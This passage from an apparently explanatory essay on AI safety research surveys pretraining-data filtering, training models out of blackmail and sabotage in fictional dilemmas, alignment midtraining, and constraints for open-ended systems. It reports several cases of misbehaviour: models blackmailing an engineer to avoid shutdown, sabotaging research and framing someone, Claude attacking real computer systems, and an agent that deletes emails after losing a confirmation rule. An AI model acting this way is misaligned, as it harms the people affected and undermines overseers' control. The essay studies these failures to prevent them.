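where v_i is the direction of feature i, with length 1. Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for informal speech. Pushing the activity one unit away from toxicity then also pushes it 0.8 units away from informal speech. In a toy transformer with 12 features and only four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers gave it more training data.

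The evidence from the language models is less direct. It comes from simple classifiers trained to detect toxicity from the activity of each attention head. On average, the classifiers were slightly more accurate in the model trained with 25% toxic data than in the clean one, and more of them were highly accurate. This fits the explanation but doesn't measure entanglement. The models with toxic data also trained on more text in total, and no comparison model received the same amount of extra clean text.

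Even so, this is the closest match in safety research to the stepping-stone argument. A clear representation of toxicity does not improve the pretrained model's toxicity score, and the data that produce the representation make the score worse, but later training can use the representation.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Filtering worked much better in a different field. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. In the version shown below, a classifier rechecked flagged documents in the final stage, so that stage lost only about 5%.

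| Test | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that stand in for dangerous biological knowledge | 43.6% | 33.9% |
| MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 45.7% | 44.7% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.6% | 76.7% |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 51.9% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 55.2% | 55.8% |

Guessing would give 25% on the biology questions, so the filter cut the model's margin above chance by about half. The model's general ability barely changed, even though the word list was crude and more than half of the documents it flagged in one test set were about something else. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that losing so much text might have effects that standard benchmarks don't detect.

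The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer can usually undo safeguards that developers add after pretraining. This fits Marosi and Antal's finding that chess models relearned a lost skill much faster than other models learned it for the first time. However, filtering didn't stop the models from using dangerous information in their prompts.

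O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two studies. Toxicity is a tendency that a model can show without precise knowledge, and the model may need to understand toxicity to avoid it. Scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, so a model that never sees them can't easily work them out. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from comparing experiments that differ in model size, data and tests. Nobody has yet filtered both kinds of text from the same model's training data and compared the results.

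The two studies also had different aims. Li and colleagues wanted a model that was able to write toxic text but didn't, while O'Brien and colleagues wanted one that lacked the ability to give the dangerous answer. Safe behaviour can depend on an ability only if it uses that ability. The biology experiments tested circuit breaking, a later safeguard that disrupts a model's internal activity on dangerous text. It still worked on the models trained on filtered data and made them more resistant to some attacks.

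In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Anthropic describes a way to confine knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses to particular modules of a model. Developers can switch these modules on or off, so they may not have to choose between keeping the knowledge and removing it.

### Training on the test or on the reasons

The same question arises when developers train a model to behave well. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training such behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4. It used three tests in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

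They began with the obvious approach, generating thousands of similar dilemmas and training the model on responses in which the AI didn't take the unethical option. In another version, the responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice. In a separate dataset, the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice.

| Training data | Tokens | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
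| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good choices | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good choices and reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like dilemmas, with about 1/28 of the data. It also carried over better to a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misbehaviour, where the model trained on advice did best and training on test-like dilemmas didn't reduce misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

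Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends Claude to have. In a separate experiment that started from a base model, training on these documents and fictional stories about AIs behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations.

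### A missing prerequisite or ordinary overfitting?

Training on the test-like dilemmas seems to have failed mostly because of ordinary overfitting. The model learned how to respond to one kind of situation, and its score there stopped being a good guide to the rest of its behaviour. To show that narrow training suppresses good behaviour, as RLVR can suppress rare correct solutions, researchers would have to find good behaviour that the model showed before the training and lost during it. Kutasov and colleagues found that narrow training didn't improve the audit results, but not that it made them worse.

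The model also doesn't seem to have lacked ethical reasoning, because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice it later trained on. It drafted each answer and then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. It could reason this way when instructed to, but didn't do so reliably when acting on its own. Kutasov and colleagues blame a gap in its earlier safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. They think that in an unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. In one of the tests, it misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

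The content of the answers mattered more than how different the dilemmas were from the test. When the researchers skipped the final rewriting step, training on the advice data left the rate of misbehaviour at 19%. Most of the improvement from the test-like dilemmas also came from adding reasons. This is the best evidence that the model needed something more general than examples of good choices, but the reasons may just have made the examples more informative.

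To test whether the broader training is a prerequisite, researchers could give models with and without it the same later training and compare how quickly they learn. Kutasov and colleagues ran an experiment close to this. They put several versions of a smaller Claude model, some of which had trained on the constitutional documents, through the same reinforcement learning for harmlessness. The versions trained on the documents stayed ahead throughout. Kutasov and colleagues say that the two kinds of training reinforce each other, although a lasting head start could also explain much of this result. Anthropic reports in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) that teaching models the content of a document describing their intended behaviour improves how they generalise from later alignment training. This finding is nearer to what the stepping-stone argument predicts.

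OpenAI had less success with a similar approach in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which trained a model on documents that portrayed either aligned or misaligned AIs. The misaligned documents made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect mostly disappeared after training on reasoning. The choice of documents made little difference on more realistic tests of conversations and agents. Broad training material is therefore not enough by itself. The two companies used different models, documents and later training, any of which might explain the different results.

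Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement in a post about research plans, not an experimental result, but it comes from an Anthropic team that investigates such failures, including cases where Claude attacked real computer systems. Lindsey also notes that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. That makes it harder to tell from a model's explanations whether it has learned the reasons or only how to state them.

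### Why safety researchers like fixed objectives

If narrow safety training carries over badly, developers might be tempted to rely less on fixed objectives. Some of the people who developed open-ended search have warned that this has its own dangers. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) describe a tension between creativity and control.

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish the designer's ideal objective, such as a capable AI that does no harm, from what the system actually rewards. In ordinary training, the designer nearly always translates that ideal directly into the score. In open-ended search, the designer rewards something else, such as novelty or survival, hoping it will eventually produce what they want. The resulting agents may then develop drives of their own. Evolution, for example, selected for survival and reproduction but produced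 people who use birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but doesn't choose the products.

They also see a benefit in this looseness. People can question the drives that evolution gave them and pursue justice or art instead, whereas a powerful AI bound to a slightly wrong objective might pursue it to disaster. But an AI that could set aside a bad objective could also set aside a good one. The argument relies on an analogy with evolution, which is a single case. Other examples from biology are mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, but the cane toads that people released in Australia to control a pest did great damage without affecting the pest. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore offer few firm recommendations.

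Hughes and colleagues (2024) favour open-ended systems in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, but they raise a similar concern. When a system with a clear objective misbehaves, its designers can at least change the objective. Open-ended systems often have no clear objective, and they are unpredictable by design. Hughes and colleagues say that nobody knows how to direct one effectively while keeping it open-ended. They regard this as a practical problem as well as a safety problem, because a system exploring all of mathematics might end up proving obscure theorems that nobody needs.

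Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, make the argument formal, using a definition from Hughes and colleagues. Let L(t, u) be the expected error when an observer who has watched a system until time t predicts what it will produce at a later time u. The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

- **Novelty:** for any t < u, there is a later time v with L(t, v) > L(t, u).
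- **Learnability:** for any t < u < v, L(u, v) < L(t, v).

Suppose an inspector studies a system in January and approves what it is likely to produce in February. The novelty condition implies that the system will eventually produce something harder to predict from the January inspection. Sheth and colleagues conclude that a single safety check is not enough, because products that look safe now may not represent later ones.

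That conclusion follows, but a system that meets the definition isn't necessarily dangerous or impossible to oversee. Learnability means that an inspector who watches until February will predict March's products better than one who stopped in January. A surprising product, such as a new theorem, may also be harmless. Real systems may not meet the definition for long. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to stop producing anything new once its walkers can cross every course its designers made possible.

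Sheth and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning, where a fixed reward gives some basis for predicting what an agent will do. Such predictions can still be wrong, as Randløv and Alstrøm found when their simulated cyclist rode in circles. Sheth and colleagues also propose that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", meaning that a system can't maximize all three at once. They support this with reasoning and examples, such as the security flaws in a fast-growing collection of add-ons for AI agents, but not with an experiment that varies the three.

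### Objectives as constraints

A developer can account for safety without making it the target. Sheth and colleagues suggest using constraints, which limit where a search may go without specifying where it should end up. If S(x) is a candidate's safety score and N(x) is its novelty, the search can maximise N(x) among candidates for which S(x) is at least some minimum.

Three imaginary robots show the difference:

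| Robot | Safety | Novelty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Tries new movements carefully | 99.5 | 6 | 105.5 |
| Tries new movements recklessly | 90 | 20 | 110 |

If safety is the only target, the robot that stands still wins. If the developer adds the safety and novelty scores together, the reckless robot wins because its high novelty outweighs its low safety. If the developer instead requires a safety score of at least 99, the careful robot wins. Extra safety above that minimum doesn't improve a candidate's ranking, so the search no longer favors candidates that sacrifice everything else for the last half point.

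POET limited difficulty, the Darwin Gödel Machine required that new agents could still edit code, and Lehman and Stanley's maze had outer walls. These constraints served capability rather than safety, but they show that constraints can leave room for discovery and even help it. This lesson still applies to the safety of powerful open-ended systems only by analogy.

Constraints can also stop a system from learning the intermediate skills that a later goal requires. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe, but a robot that is never allowed to fall while learning to walk would probably not discover the leg swing it needs. Where failure is harmless, as in a simulation, a developer can allow it during training and apply the constraint only when the robot enters the real world. The experiment by Li and colleagues suggests the same approach for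 language models, because excluding toxic text from pretraining made it harder to stop the model from writing such text later.

When failures are harmful, just testing a candidate can do damage. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore proposed a benchmark in which a search must find as many new behaviours as possible without trying any that crash into a wall. This is harder than discarding bad candidates after testing them, because the search has to predict which ones will be bad.

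A constraint also has to stay in force. Sheth and colleagues describe an AI agent that was told to ask before acting on a user's emails. When its working memory filled up, the software compressed the memory and lost the instruction, and the agent began deleting emails. They present this as an early sign of the risks of open-ended systems, but the agent was pursuing an ordinary task and had lost a constraint, so the incident is weak evidence about systems without objectives.

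How a developer imposes a constraint therefore matters as much as what it forbids. A rule that a model learns through training may not carry over to new situations, just as Claude's good behaviour in conversations didn't carry over to its work as an agent. A program that checks every action doesn't depend on what the model has learned, but it can enforce only rules that code can check, such as "never delete an email without confirmation", and not rules like "never manipulate anyone".
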